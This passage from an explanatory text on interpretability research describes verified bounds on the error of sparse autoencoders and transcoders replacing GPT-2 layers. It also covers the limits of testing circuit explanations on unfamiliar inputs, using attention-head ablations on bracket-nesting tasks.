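A test of feature stability would score the second replacement higher, even though it misses the change in the layer entirely. Ladner and Althoff give an extreme case in which a replacement has the same features active on every input, so its overlap would be 1 whatever the model did.

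### A guaranteed limit on the gap

Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure the gap between each layer and its replacement. For a transcoder T, they look for the smallest δ such that

|MLP(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

holds for every entry of the output and every activation h in the box. For an autoencoder, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). An optimiser that finds a gap of 2 proves that δ is at least 2, but it could have missed a larger one. For an upper limit, they use a verifier, a program that calculates what a whole set of inputs can produce.

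Suppose a layer outputs x, its replacement outputs 0.9x, and x lies between 0 and 1. Bounding the outputs separately gives ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.9, which allow a gap of up to 1. The verifier instead tracks how both outputs depend on the same x, so it can subtract them first, get 0.1x, and prove that the gap is at most 0.1. Real layers are not linear, so the verifier approximates them with linear functions and adds an allowance for the error. The resulting limit is always valid but may be much larger than the true gap.

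In GPT-2, the typical limit for the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that altered inputs caused in the residual stream. Both the limits and the gaps that the optimiser found rose in later layers, so the verifier's caution can't be the only reason the limits rose. Part of the rise could reflect larger activations in later layers, because δ is not scaled to their size.

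The researchers then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the range of errors that the verifier could not rule out. This lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%, and the optimiser also found smaller gaps. The average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

The improvement is large, but the new limit is still loose. Its median was about 50, while half the boxes extended less than 0.7 from their centre in any direction. For those boxes, using the original sentence's activation for every paraphrase would be wrong by at most 1.4 in any entry. Retraining also seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate near the original sentences. In a separate test with boxes that extended only 0.01 from the original activation, the median limit rose from 11 to 30, though it fell by 70% in boxes ten times wider. Ladner and Althoff attribute the rise in the smallest boxes to a known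 trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The guarantee also applies to only one layer at a time. Extending it to the whole network would require each block's possible outputs to fit inside the next block's box, and the boxes are still too small for that. A limit on a layer's error doesn't automatically limit the error in an explanation. Shi and colleagues point out that the usual method of tracing influence through transcoders doesn't carry the approximation error into the strength it assigns to each connection.

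### What agreement on new inputs leaves open

A decomposition can pass a test on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another, as one-hot attention did on new structures and deeper nesting. The most informative inputs are those for which competing explanations predict different outputs. A broad new dataset may contain few of them, just as ordinary test sets contain few inputs near a classifier's decision boundaries. Comparing outputs also cannot distinguish algorithms that always give the same output, such as two correct sorting programs.

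An explanation can also predict a model's behaviour on new inputs correctly while being wrong about the mechanism. Li and colleagues found attention heads that singled out the positions where a string broke the nesting rule. Models with such heads on familiar strings usually followed the rule on unfamiliar ones. To test whether the heads carried out the rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on unfamiliar strings fell in models with one type of head but rose in models with another. The presence of the second type therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though those heads interfered with it.

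The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. A part that looks dispensable on the original data may therefore matter on new inputs, and a circuit that omits it would fail on them.

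Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs can be ambiguous too, because the target model may switch mechanisms. The models that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket could not have done so on familiar strings, where that rule gets half the negative examples wrong. A decomposition could therefore describe their computation correctly on familiar strings and still fail on unfamiliar ones. To distinguish this from a decomposition that was also wrong on familiar strings, researchers would need to compare the internal values of the decomposition and the target model on both kinds of string.
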